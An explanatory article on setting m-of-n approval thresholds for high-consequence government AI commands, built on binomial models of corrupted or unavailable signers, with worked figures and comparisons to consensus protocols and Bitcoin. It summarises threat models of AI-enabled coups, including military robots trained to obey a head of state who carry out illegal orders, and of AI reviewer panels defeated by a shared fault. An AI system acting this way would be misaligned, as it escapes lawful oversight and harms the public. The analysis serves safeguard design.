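# Choosing m-of-n approval thresholds for government AI from the probabilities that signers are corrupted or unavailable

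## What an m-of-n rule does and how it can fail

An m-of-n rule requires at least m people out of a designated group of n to approve an action before it takes effect. The number m is called the threshold. Companies use such rules for signing cheques, armed forces for handling nuclear weapons, and cryptocurrency holders for guarding their funds. In a government's AI systems, the rule would cover high-consequence commands, such as sending a large force of autonomous weapons into action or removing a model's safeguards. The members of the group are called signers because they usually approve a command by signing it with a secret cryptographic key. In some designs, AI systems are signers too.

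A government that adopts such a rule has to choose m and n. Raising the threshold makes it harder for a small group to misuse the AI system, but it also makes it more likely that a death, a failed phone line or a stubborn official will block a command the country needs. The choice depends on how likely the signers are to fail in each of these ways.

### Two of three

Suppose an AI system carries out certain commands only when two of three officials have signed them. The officials are the defence minister, a senior judge and the head of an oversight agency. This is a 2-of-3 rule, with m equal to two and n equal to three. No official can authorise a command alone, but any two can. For example, the minister and the judge can act while the agency head is in hospital, or against the agency head's wishes.

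Cryptography can enforce an m-of-n rule without a clerk or guard to count approvals. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from an older puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Shamir instead splits a secret number, such as a signing key, into n pieces, so that any m pieces recover it and m − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it. For a 2-of-3 rule, the method uses a straight line. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each official holds one other point on the line. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the secret. A single point is compatible with every possible height, so its holder learns nothing about the secret. Higher thresholds use curves that take more points to determine.

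### Wrongful authorizations and blocked commands

An m-of-n rule can fail in two ways. A wrongful authorization (W) occurs when an illegitimate command gathers m approvals. A blocked command (B) occurs when a legitimate command fails to gather m approvals in time. W and B also denote the probabilities of these events, given that someone tries to issue such a command. They do not account for how often such attempts occur or for the chance that the AI system acts without waiting for the approvals.

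Raising m lowers W and raises B. With three signers and a threshold of one, a single corrupted official can authorize a wrongful command, while a legitimate command fails only if all three officials are missing. At a threshold of two, it takes two corrupted officials to authorize a wrongful command or two missing ones to block a legitimate one. At three, a wrongful command needs all three officials to be corrupted, but one missing official blocks a legitimate command. This pattern holds whatever the probabilities are, because every set of signatures that satisfies a threshold of three also satisfies a threshold of two. The higher threshold can therefore never let through an illegitimate command that the lower one would have stopped, or let through a legitimate command that the lower one would have blocked. This assumes that signers behave the same way under either threshold. An official who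 knows that four colleagues must also sign may read the papers less carefully, in which case raising m improves safety less than it would if everyone read with the same care.

Adding signers while keeping m fixed has the opposite effect, because more people can stand in for a missing colleague but a plotter also has more people to try. Changing both numbers together can reduce both risks. When one official has sole authority, a wrongful authorization requires corrupting only that person, and a command is blocked if that person is unavailable. Under a 2-of-3 rule, each failure takes two officials, so both risks fall as long as officials fail rarely and do not fail together. Shamir recommended a threshold just over half the group, which is four when a key is split among seven signers. The key then survives the loss of any three pieces, and thieves who obtain three of the remaining four still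 cannot rebuild it. This threshold is a natural starting point, but it guards against equal numbers of losses and thefts, and a government has no particular reason to think that the two are equally likely or equally harmful.

Governments have faced both of these failures for as long as they have had nuclear weapons. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma, which the political scientist Arceneaux describes as the need for weapons to always launch when ordered but never without proper authorisation. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, testimony to the US Senate, Feaver (2017) explained why a government cannot maximise both. Giving lower-ranking commanders launch authority in advance protects against an enemy who strikes the leadership first, but it also raises the risk that a confused or disobedient commander uses a weapon. Locks and codes reduce that risk, but a design that makes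 the arsenal more likely to "fail impotent" can weaken deterrence. Feaver said that no single solution is optimal, that reviews had occasionally found the risks on one side to be larger than anyone had understood, and that the right balance shifts with technology and the international situation. The nuclear record therefore supports the general trade-off but provides no values of m and n that a government could copy.

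### Why the rule comes up for government AI

The case for requiring several people to approve AI commands starts from rulers' dependence on others. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) points out that even dictators need soldiers to fight and civil servants to administer, and many of these people can refuse. Soldiers have often refused to help in coups, and officials have resigned rather than carry out instructions they thought wrong. AI systems that replace these people could be loyal to one leader, who would no longer need anyone's consent.

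Such systems can arise without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, a military buys AI-controlled robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, presses for robots that obey presidential orders, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. In some circumstances, the robots will carry out illegal orders. The argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence, and this path also requires armed forces to widely replace people with it.

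Nuclear command shows how much now depends on the people who carry out orders. Under US Air Force doctrine the President alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, which is a 1-of-1 rule. The requirement for more than one person comes further down, where two officers in a missile crew must turn their keys at the same moment. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, a study of nuclear command, control and communications, says people usually answer worries about a reckless president by arguing that the many people between the order and the launch would defy an obviously insane command. Wellerstein finds this argument weak, since a bad order may not look insane and subordinates may feel bound to obey it. If obedient AI systems replaced those subordinates, even this weak safeguard would be gone. An m-of-n rule at the top would restore some of the need for cooperation, but among far fewer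 people. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, but even a few battalions are hundreds or thousands of people, compared with four signers under an m-of-n rule that requires four.

Several of the report's proposals amount to rules of this kind. It proposes that orders to military AI systems should either pass through several officials in the ordinary hierarchy or require approval from several high-ranking officials, possibly with a judicial veto. Larger changes in strategic objectives could require more approvers than smaller ones. Inside AI projects, access to models without guardrails could require permission from more than one party, and models could refuse to help with research that has both safe and dangerous uses until several people have approved it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge that two people might conspire to write and approve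 malicious code, which would be a wrongful authorization under a 2-of-2 rule.

The proposals do not specify m or n, give a probability that an approver is corrupt, or discuss what should happen when approvers cannot be reached. These omissions matter because the report also warns that burdensome safeguards are harder to introduce and easier for a power-seeking leader to remove. A threshold that blocked legitimate orders in an emergency would give such a leader a good argument for abolishing it.

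US policy in 2026 has concentrated on keeping AI under human command. A presidential memorandum of June 5 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI respects the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). A chain of command ends in one person, so an AI system that fully respects it could still answer to a single leader. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would have the Pentagon ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but one commander could meet that standard alone.

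### How a signer fails

W and B describe the whole group, and they depend on two probabilities for each signer. The corruption probability, a, is the chance that a given signer approves an illegitimate command. The unavailability probability, u, is the chance that a given signer does not approve a legitimate command within the time allowed. A signer counts as corrupted regardless of motive, so the term covers an honest judge who signs a forged order and a judge whose key a thief has used.

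| What happens to the signer | Faced with an illegitimate command | Faced with a legitimate command | Counts under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coerced | Signs under threat | Withholds the signature under threat | Both |
| Colluding | Signs as part of the plot | Withholds the signature to protect the plot | Both |
| Deceived | Believes it legitimate and signs | Believes it forged or unlawful and declines | Both |
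| Key stolen | The thief signs | Cannot sign if the thief took the only copy | Corruption, sometimes both |
| Killed | No signature | No signature | Unavailability |
| Unreachable | No signature | No signature | Unavailability |
| Refusing | No signature, as the rule intends | No signature | Unavailability |

Four of the seven entries can raise both a and u, so the two probabilities don't really describe separate kinds of people, although the simplest models assume they do.

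Killing a signer makes them unavailable, and the remedy can leave the rule more vulnerable to corruption. Wellerstein considers the objection that an adversary could "game" a group rule by eliminating one of the people who must assent, and suggests that the rule could fall back to a single decision-maker under conditions fixed in advance. This would remove much of the incentive to kill a signer, but it would also lower m to one whenever those conditions hold. Anyone who could bring about or fake those conditions would then need only one corrupted official.

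Refusal is the hardest entry to classify because it is a failure only when the command is legitimate. The threshold cannot determine legitimacy, since it only counts signatures. Forethought treats human reluctance to follow illegal orders as a crucial check on power. The same reluctance blocks a lawful command when the signer misjudges the law or cannot bear the consequences, and Feaver asked the Senate whether the operators at the end of the nuclear chain would carry out even a valid order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar raise the case of a constitutional crisis in which authorities disagree about what is legal. The models are least useful in such a crisis because they assume that every command is plainly legitimate or plainly not.

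### Probability, independence and the signing window

A probability is a number between zero and one that measures how likely an event is. An engineer can use records of breakdowns to estimate the probability that a pump or switch will fail. No comparable record exists of ministers who faced blackmail over an AI system, so any value of a, such as one in ten, would be a judgement, and well-informed people could reasonably disagree about it.

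Calculating a group's chance of failure from each signer's chance requires a further assumption, such as that the signers fail independently. Two signers fail independently if learning that one has failed does not change the probability that the other has. Suppose that the minister and the judge each have a one-in-ten chance of approving an illegitimate command. If they fail independently, the chance that both approve it is one in a hundred. If they rely on the same intelligence briefing, and a forged briefing is the only thing that could mislead either of them, they fail together and the chance is one in ten, even though the rule and the individual probabilities are the same. Much of the safety that a threshold seems to offer therefore depends on signers failing independently, and an adversary has every reason to look for ways to make them fail together.

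Whether a signer is available depends partly on the signing window, the period within which the approvals must arrive. An official on a six-hour flight without a secure line is unavailable for a command that needs signatures within an hour, but available for one that can wait until tomorrow. Because u depends on both the signer and the window, the same seven people might be a safe group for approving a change to an AI system's long-term objectives and a poor one for approving its defence against an attack already under way. Wellerstein records speed as one of the main arguments for leaving nuclear decisions to one person. Feaver held that the best reforms give leaders more time to deliberate without making the weapons unusable in a crisis. A longer window lowers u and gives signers a better chance to spot a deception, but it also gives a plotter longer to threaten them.

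### Where the models come from

The mathematics for calculating W and B from a and u predates the problem of government AI. Reliability engineers worked out how often a machine fails when it needs some minimum number of its parts to function. Economists asked how many committee members should have to agree before an organisation accepts a project, given that members sometimes approve bad projects and reject good ones. People who store cryptocurrency face the choice of threshold most directly, since a stolen or lost key can cost them their money.

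No published work appears to have fitted these models to a group of officials who control a government's AI. The nearest proposals concern approval inside automated systems. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a panel of AI validators that certifies actions before they go ahead. Validators are added one at a time, skipping any whose errors are too closely correlated with those of validators already on the panel. Riskier actions require a greater weight of approval and a stricter limit on correlation. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), on authorization for "sovereign AI systems", combines a threshold of approvals with a limit on rejections and a veto for designated evaluators, and it escalates cases that meet the test for neither approval nor rejection. Its threshold also rises with risk, but is set in advance as part of the governance settings rather than derived from the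 probability that an evaluator is corrupt or absent.

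## The binomial model for independent signers

The simplest way to calculate W and B is to treat an approval panel like a machine that needs a minimum number of working parts. The handbook of the US standards agency NIST calls such a machine an "r out of n" system and lists the calculation's assumptions: every component has the same probability of working, and each works or fails independently of the others. For signers, the first assumption means that a and u are the same for everyone on the panel.

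### From one signer to a panel

Suppose that the defence minister, the judge and the agency head operate under the 2-of-3 rule, and that each has a 5% chance of approving an illegitimate command. Because their decisions are independent, the chance that the minister and the judge approve it while the agency head refuses is the product 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.002375. Each of the other two pairs is equally likely to be the only two who approve, so the chance that exactly two officials approve is three times as large, or 0.007125. The chance that all three approve is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.000125. Adding the last two probabilities gives W = 0.00725, about one in 138.

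The general formula repeats these steps for any m and n:

W = Σ C(n, k) · aᵏ · (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = m, m + 1, …, n

Here k is the number of corrupted signers. The term aᵏ is the chance that k particular people all approve the illegitimate command, and (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the chance that everyone else refuses. C(n, k), read as "n choose k", is the number of possible groups of k people in a panel of n. For example, C(3, 2) is three because three officials can form three pairs. The sum starts at m because the plot succeeds whenever at least m signers are corrupted.

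For B, the question is how many absences the panel can survive. A legitimate command needs m signatures, so it can lose n − m signers and still go ahead, but one more absence blocks it:

B = Σ C(n, j) · uʲ · (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = n − m + 1, …, n

The terms mean the same as before, and j is the number of unavailable signers. One can also count the signers who are present, add up the probabilities that m or more of them sign, and subtract the total from one. *Tables of Component Reliability for Binomial Redundancy Applications*, a NASA technical note (Bien, 1969), gives both versions and recommends the one with fewer terms. The other version then serves as a check.

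### Seven signers

Suppose that a government appoints seven signers, each with a corruption probability of 0.05 and an unavailability probability of 0.10. Both values are illustrative. Under a 4-of-7 rule, an illegitimate command goes through if four, five, six or seven of them approve it, so the sum for W has four terms:

| Corrupted signers | Groups of that size | Chance for one particular group | Product |
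|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 4 | 35 | 0.05⁴ × 0.95³ = 0.00000535859 | 0.00018755 |
| Exactly 5 | 21 | 0.05⁵ × 0.95² = 0.00000028203 | 0.00000592 |
| Exactly 6 | 7 | 0.05⁶ × 0.95 = 0.00000001484 | 0.00000010 |
| All 7 | 1 | 0.05⁷ = 0.00000000078 | 0.0000000008 |

The products add up to 0.00019, or about one wrongful authorization in 5,200 attempts. The same rule blocks a legitimate command when four or more signers are unavailable. The largest term in that sum is 35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³, or 0.00255, and the other three bring B to 0.0027. The same method gives the results for the neighbouring thresholds:

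| Rule | W (a = 0.05) | Roughly | B (u = 0.10) | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-7 | 0.0038 | 1 in 270 | 0.00018 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 4-of-7 | 0.00019 | 1 in 5,200 | 0.0027 | 1 in 370 |
| 5-of-7 | 0.000006 | 1 in 170,000 | 0.026 | 1 in 39 |
| 6-of-7 | 0.0000001 | 1 in 10 million | 0.15 | 1 in 7 |

At the extremes, a 1-of-7 rule would let through 30% of illegitimate commands, and a 7-of-7 rule would block 52% of legitimate ones.

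Each step down the table divides W by a larger number, first by about 19, then by 32 and then by 58, while B grows by factors of about 15, 9 and 6. In absolute terms, however, the last step adds very little safety. Going from five required signatures to six prevents about six wrongful authorizations in every million attempts but blocks about twelve more legitimate commands in every hundred. B rises this much because a 6-of-7 rule works only when at most one signer is missing. If each of the seven is missing a tenth of the time, all seven are available only 48% of the time and exactly one is missing another 37%. The best row depends on how much harm each failure does and how often each kind of command comes up.

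Unlike the rules in the other rows, the 4-of-7 rule takes the same number of failures, four, to defeat in either direction. If a and u were equal, W and B would therefore be equal. Shamir's recommendation of a threshold just over half the group gives this balance. In the example, B is 14 times as large as W solely because u is twice as large as a.

That factor of 14 shows how strongly the results depend on the inputs. Under the 4-of-7 rule, 97% of W comes from its first term, the case with exactly m corrupted signers. W is therefore close to C(n, m) · aᵐ when a is small, so a proportional error in a is raised to the power m. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Consensus Network*, use the same approximation for groups of computers. They find that when a group can tolerate f failures, making each member ten times as reliable cuts the group's failure rate by a factor of about 10ᶠ⁺¹.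 Under the 4-of-7 rule, cutting a from 0.05 to 0.005 would cut W by a factor of about 9,000. Likewise, an official who puts a at 0.05 when the true value is 0.10 understates the chance of a wrongful authorization by a factor of 14.

### Why the size of the panel matters

People often describe a threshold as a fraction, such as a two-thirds majority. Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, build their model on the fraction m/n alone. They treat a 2-of-3 rule as formally equivalent to a 4-of-6 rule, and they leave any difference between the two to future research. In the binomial model the difference is large:

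| Rule | W (a = 0.05) | B (u = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 0.0073 | 0.028 |
| 4-of-6 | 0.000086 | 0.016 |
| 6-of-9 | 0.0000012 | 0.0083 |

At a two-thirds threshold, doubling the panel from three to six signers makes a wrongful authorization 84 times less likely and a blocked command less likely too. A government that has fixed the fraction but not the panel size therefore still has most of the decision to make.

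Larger panels do better because the share of signers who fail varies less. If three signers are each missing a tenth of the time, two absences at once remove two thirds of the panel. With 300 such signers, the number missing will nearly always be close to 30, and a two-thirds rule can still be met with 100 missing. Bien's tables list how reliable each component must be for a whole system to work 99% of the time, and this requirement also falls as the system grows. Bien applied them to a spacecraft radiator made of several hundred sealed chambers, any of which a meteoroid might puncture. If 60% of the components must work, each has to be 85% reliable in a system of ten, 74% in a system of 50, 70% in a system of 100 and 63.5% in a system of 1,000, which is not far above the 60% that must work.

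Enlarging the panel brings B towards zero only if u is below the share of absences that the rule can tolerate, which is one third under a two-thirds rule. If u is 0.4 because of a short signing window, for example, B rises as the panel grows, from 0.35 for a 2-of-3 rule to 0.46 for 4-of-6 and 0.52 for 6-of-9. Similarly, a larger panel reduces W only if a is below m/n.

Within those limits, a government can make up for more corruptible signers by using more of them. Under a 5-of-9 rule, W is 0.0056 when each signer has a corruption probability of 0.15. Under a 2-of-3 rule, W is higher, at 0.0073, even when each signer's probability is only 0.05. This would help a government that cannot find many people it fully trusts, but it depends on the nine signers being corrupted independently.

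### From tolerated faults to probabilities

Computer scientists have recently applied this arithmetic to consensus protocols, the rules that keep several computers, called nodes, in agreement about the same record while some of them fail. Designers usually state a protocol's strength as the number of faults, f, that it tolerates. The protocol is guaranteed to work only if there are no more than f faults. Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, object that any number of nodes can fail, with some probability, so no protocol can honestly offer this kind of guarantee. They replace it with the probability that the protocol is safe, meaning that the working nodes never disagree, and the probability that it is live, meaning that requests eventually go through. They calculate both by adding up the probabilities of every combination of failed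 nodes that the protocol survives.

Their first example is Raft, in which an elected leader copies each instruction to the other nodes and treats it as final once a majority has stored it. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) specifies that Raft keeps running while any majority of the nodes is up, and that nodes fail only by stopping. In the usual description, three Raft nodes tolerate one fault. Frank and colleagues find that if each node fails 1% of the time, a three-node system is safe and live 99.97% of the time. This is one minus the binomial sum for B under a 2-of-3 rule with u = 0.01. The figure doesn't measure W, because Raft assumes that nodes never send false messages.

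They also find that nine nodes that each fail 8% of the time are as reliable as the three better ones, at 99.97%. If the weaker machines cost a tenth as much, the larger group costs about a third as much as the smaller one. The government equivalent would be replacing three officials who can almost always be reached with nine who are each unavailable 8% of the time.

The second example, PBFT, does allow for lying. Castro and Liskov designed it in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (1999). The nodes exchange votes in several rounds and act only when a large majority of the votes match, so a group of 3f + 1 nodes stays correct even if f of them behave maliciously. Four nodes therefore tolerate one fault, and so do five, so by the usual count the fifth is a waste of money. Frank and colleagues calculate that, with a 1% failure rate, adding the fifth node makes PBFT 42 to 60 times safer and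 only 1.67 times less live. Recomputing the sums gives a factor of about 60 for safety. Their paper does not explain the figure of 42.

The improvement comes from the threshold. Four PBFT nodes need three matching votes and five need four, so the change corresponds to moving from a 3-of-4 rule to a 4-of-5 rule. The loss of liveness equals the rise in B, from 0.00059 to 0.00098. PBFT's safety does not correspond as directly to W, because PBFT becomes unsafe when malicious nodes can help two different majorities reach contradictory decisions. Any two groups of four nodes out of five share at least three members, so three malicious nodes can be enough, whereas a plot against a 4-of-5 approval rule needs four corrupted signers. For an approval rule with a = 0.01, the same move cuts W by a factor of about 80.

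Five nodes are safer than seven, although seven tolerate two faults. With seven nodes and a threshold of five, three malicious nodes can break safety, the same number as with five nodes, but there are more nodes that could turn malicious. Comparing only the number of tolerated faults misses this, and would mislead the designer of an approval panel in the same way.

Frank and colleagues suggest that a node's failure probability could also represent human trust, with a low value for a long-standing contractual partner and a high one for a member of an enemy state. They cite failure records for machines but none for trust. They calculate all their figures on the simplifying assumption that nodes fail independently, although they describe how faults cluster around software updates and newly discovered vulnerabilities.

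### Where the exponential safety comes from

In the two-thirds panels above, W fell by a factor of 84 when the panel grew from three to six and by a further factor of 75 when it grew from six to nine. These factors are roughly constant for equal steps, so W is falling exponentially. Going from 2-of-3 to 4-of-6 forces a plotter to corrupt two more people, which multiplies the chance of success by 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400. It also gives the plotter 15 possible groups instead of three, which raises the chance fivefold. The small remaining difference comes from the additional signer who must refuse. The number of possible groups never grows fast enough to cancel the repeated multiplication by 0.05.

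Li and colleagues show that, in general, when failures are rare, the logarithm of a group's failure rate falls almost linearly as the number of tolerated faults rises. The Condorcet jury theorem is an older, related result. It holds that if jurors err independently and are each right more often than wrong, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Malkhi, Reiter and Wool, in *The Load and Availability of Byzantine Quorum Systems*, use Condorcet's name for groups of servers whose chance of total failure approaches zero as the group grows, whenever each server fails less than half the time. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a paper on AI coding agents, gives a bound on the majority's probability of error. If each voter errs with a probability of at most ½ − γ, every two voters added multiply that bound by 1 − 4γ². For voters who err 5% of the time, the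 factor is 0.19.

All of these results depend on the signers being independent, because only independent probabilities can simply be multiplied. The one-in-10-million figure for the 6-of-7 rule is approximately 0.05 to the sixth power, multiplied by the seven possible groups of six signers. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* gives a computer-checked proof but notes that no proof can justify the decision to treat the voters as independent. If one event can corrupt several signers together, their probabilities can no longer simply be multiplied. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proves that a single shared fault can reach enough AI reviewers to authorize an action, however large the panel is.

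Engineers who use the formula tend to say plainly that it assumes independence. In *Binomial Distribution And The "k-out-of-n" Case*, a teaching note from NASA's Kennedy Space Center, Adams works through a rescue mission that needs six of eight helicopters, each 80% reliable. The formula gives a 79.7% chance of success, but Adams notes that this does not account for common-cause failure. Castro and Liskov treat independence as something the operator must create by giving each node different software, a different administrator and a different master password.

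## Choosing m from the costs of the two failures

The binomial model gives W and B for each threshold, but choosing a threshold also requires the stakes ratio. That ratio, together with a, u and n, determines the best threshold if signers fail independently and with the same probabilities.

### The stakes ratio

The stakes ratio, R, compares the harm at risk from illegitimate commands with the harm at risk from blocking legitimate ones:

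R = (illegitimate attempts per year × loss from one wrongful authorization) ÷ (legitimate commands per year × loss from one blocked command)

Suppose a government needs ten legitimate commands a year and expects one illegitimate attempt every ten years. Illegitimate attempts are a hundredth as common as legitimate commands, so if a wrongful authorization does 10,000 times as much harm as a blocked command, R is 100. Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so the government can measure them in money, lives or any other unit, as long as it uses the same one for both.

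The expected loss under a threshold is the average yearly harm from both failures together. Taking the harm from blocking every legitimate command as one unit, it comes to:

Expected loss = B + R × W

For the seven signers with a = 0.05 and u = 0.10, the losses are:

| Rule | R = 1 | R = 100 | R = 1,000 | R = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-7 | 0.0039 | 0.38 | 3.8 | 3,800 |
| 4-of-7 | 0.0029 | 0.022 | 0.20 | 190 |
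| 5-of-7 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.032 | 6.1 |
| 6-of-7 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 7-of-7 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The best threshold is 4-of-7 when R is 1 or 100, 5-of-7 when R is 1,000 and 6-of-7 when R is 1,000,000. A wrong choice matters more at some values of R than at others. At R = 100, choosing 5-of-7 instead of 4-of-7 raises the expected loss by only about a fifth. At R = 1,000, choosing 4-of-7 instead of 5-of-7 multiplies the loss by six, and choosing 6-of-7 multiplies it by nearly five.

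### When one more signature is worth requiring

Raising the threshold from m to m + 1 changes the outcome only when exactly m signers approve. The command is then blocked, whether or not it is legitimate. Going from four signatures to five lowers W by 0.000188, the chance that exactly four signers are corrupted, and raises B by 0.0230, the chance that exactly four are available. Requiring a fifth signature therefore prevents more loss than it causes only if R is above 0.0230 ÷ 0.000188, or about 122.

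The same comparison works for any m. The number of possible groups of m signers appears on both sides and cancels, so another signature is worth requiring when:

R > ((1 − u)/a)ᵐ × (u/(1 − a))ⁿ⁻ᵐ

The right-hand side measures how strongly the signatures indicate that a command is legitimate. In the example, a signer is 18 times as likely to sign a legitimate command as an illegitimate one (0.90 against 0.05), and 9.5 times as likely to withhold a signature from an illegitimate command as from a legitimate one (0.95 against 0.10). Four signatures with three missing are therefore 18⁴ ÷ 9.5³, or about 122, times as likely on a legitimate command as on an illegitimate one. Acting on them is worthwhile unless the stakes on the illegitimate side are more than 122 times those on the legitimate side.

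Replacing one missing signature with a present one multiplies this figure by 18 × 9.5, or 171, so R must be 171 times higher to justify each further signature. The fourth is worth requiring once R passes 0.72, the fifth at 122, the sixth at about 20,900 and the seventh at about 3.6 million. Because the required R keeps rising, a government can add signatures one at a time and stop when the next one is not worth requiring.

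### Sah's formula

Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, gives the result of this search directly. In the notation used here, the best m is the smallest whole number at or above:

[ln R + n ln((1 − a)/u)] ÷ ln[(1 − a)(1 − u)/(a u)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For R = 1,000, the numerator is 6.91 + 15.76 and the denominator is 5.14, the logarithm of 171. The quotient is 4.41, so the best rule is 5-of-7. If the quotient is a whole number below n, setting m to that number or to the next one up is equally good.

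Sah wrote about systems of components, such as electrical relays, that can fail to close or fail to open when they should. Failing to close corresponds to a signer being unavailable, and failing to open corresponds to a signer being corrupted. Ben-Dov had solved the problem in 1980 for the case where both system failures cost the same and both situations are equally common, that is, R = 1. In 1988 Sah and Stiglitz, who were studying committees that vote on projects, allowed the costs to differ and found a condition that the best threshold satisfies. The condition does not give the threshold directly, and to study how the threshold changes they had to approximate the binomial distribution and treat the number of signatures as continuous.

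A threshold is only one way to combine approvals. *Optimal Design of Systems Subject to Two Types of Error*, a paper on relay circuits and juries, gives conditions under which a k-out-of-n rule is the best possible design. A threshold is the best design when signers are identical, independent and more likely to sign legitimate commands than illegitimate ones, because it doesn't matter which of them signed and each extra signature is further evidence that the command is legitimate.

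The formula also shows that Shamir's bare majority is best when the panel has an odd number of signers, a equals u, and R equals 1. Sah proves that the threshold should be more than half the panel if R is above 1 and signers are at least as likely to be corrupted as unavailable.

As the panel grows, R has less effect on the best fraction. In the running example, each additional signer raises the quotient by 0.44, while R contributes the same amount whatever the panel's size. At R = 1,000, the best rule requires 5 of 7 signers (71%), 11 of 21 (52%) or 46 of 101 (46%). The required share falls because a large panel provides so much evidence that the stakes hardly affect it.

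The formula holds only if 1 − u exceeds a, that is, if a signer is more likely to approve a legitimate command than an illegitimate one. A very short signing window could violate this condition. Suppose a command must gather its signatures within five minutes and each signer has only a 3% chance of answering in time, while a plotter who chooses the moment might have a 5% chance of getting each signature. A signature would then be evidence that the command is illegitimate. Sah shows that in such cases the best rule requires either no signatures or all n. With these numbers, the best rule switches from none to all at almost exactly R = 1, and above that a 7-of-7 rule would block practically every legitimate command. Forbidding the command outright would do slightly better, although Sah does not consider that option. If 1 − u equals a, signatures carry no information, and the choice again depends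 only on whether R is above or below 1.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested thresholds chosen this way on real votes. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models, which had to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to questions. They estimated the models' error rates on half of the items, used those rates to pick a threshold for each committee, and measured the losses on the other half. Simple majority voting gave an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing thresholds from the costs while assuming independent errors reduced it to 52.50, and allowing for shared errors reduced it to 50.77.

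This is good evidence that weighing the costs beats a default majority even when the independence assumption is wrong. But the test only covered values of R from 0.25 to 4, and a government worried about coups would probably use much larger ones. Li and Hai could also measure error rates because each test item had a known right answer. They separately prove that a higher R never calls for a lower threshold, however the signers' failures are related.

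### A model from Bitcoin

Ray and Saraswathi study the same trade-off for people who store bitcoin, and they come to a surprising conclusion about security. Companies commonly sell 2-of-3 arrangements, and Ray and Saraswathi argue that owners should choose a threshold by minimising expected loss instead of following such conventions. In their model, τ stands for the threshold fraction m/n. The owner can gather enough signatures with probability p, and a thief can do so with probability q. If the owner cannot, the coins are lost whether or not a thief takes them. If both can, the owner loses the coins half the time. For coins worth V, the expected loss is:

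V(1 − p) + ½ V p q

They assume that p = 1 − gτ²/2 and q = 1 − hτ²/2. Their own names for g and h are a and b, which would clash with the corruption probability here. The parameter g sets how fast the owner's chance falls as the threshold rises, and h does the same for the thief. The loss is lowest at:

τ* = √((h − g)/(g h))

This requires h to exceed g, so that raising the threshold hurts the thief more than the owner. For g = 1 and h = 2.5, which Ray and Saraswathi use in an illustration, τ* is 0.77, between 3-of-4 and 4-of-5. At that threshold, the owner would be locked out 30% of the time, and a thief could gather enough signatures 25% of the time.

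In this model, better security calls for a higher threshold. Moving keys from a drawer to a safe raises h, which raises τ*. Ray and Saraswathi acknowledge that one might expect a safe to let the owner lower the threshold, but they reply that a lower risk of theft reduces the total expected loss and so makes a high threshold "cheaper".

Sah proves that in the binomial model, when R is at least 1, lowering the corruption probability a never raises the best threshold and can reduce it. For seven signers with u = 0.10 and R = 1,000, the best rule is 6-of-7 if a is 0.10, 5-of-7 if a is 0.05 and 4-of-7 if a is 0.01.

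The two models disagree because they represent security differently. Ray and Saraswathi treat it as the rate at which a thief's chance of success falls as the threshold rises, so raising the threshold removes more of that chance when keys are more secure. In the binomial model, more secure signers leave less risk for another signature to remove. Requiring a fifth signature lowers W by 0.000188 when a is 0.05, but by only 0.00000034 when a is 0.01.

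The binomial result is the better guide for a government because it follows from the chance that each signer is corrupted, whereas Ray and Saraswathi chose their curves because those curves give a neat solution. With g = 1 and h = 2.5, the thief's curve even gives a negative probability when τ is above 0.89. On this evidence, a government that improves its vetting of signers has no reason to raise the threshold as well. The seven-signer example does support their parallel claim about availability, since with R = 1,000, cutting u from 0.10 to 0.01 moves the best rule from 5-of-7 to 6-of-7.

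Treating 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 as the same rule is also a problem, because at R = 1,000 the expected loss is 7.3 under 2-of-3 and 0.10 under 4-of-6. The best rule is 3-of-3 for a panel of three and 4-of-6 for a panel of six, so no single fraction suits both.

The model also assumes that the owner's access and the thief's access are independent. When a reader on a Bitcoin forum objected that both depend on the same keys, Ray and Saraswathi agreed that they are not strictly independent and left the correlation to future work. The owner and thief compete for the same coins, so the formula multiplies p and q, which requires independence. A government's expected loss is instead the sum of the expected harms from two kinds of event, and that sum is correct whether or not W and B are related.

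A more basic obstacle to borrowing the model is that it has no stakes ratio. A thief can take at most V, and an owner who is locked out also loses V. With an army of robots, carrying out a wrongful command could do far more harm than blocking a legitimate one. Ray and Saraswathi extend their model to thresholds that change over time, but losses are still capped at V.

### A ceiling on wrongful authorizations

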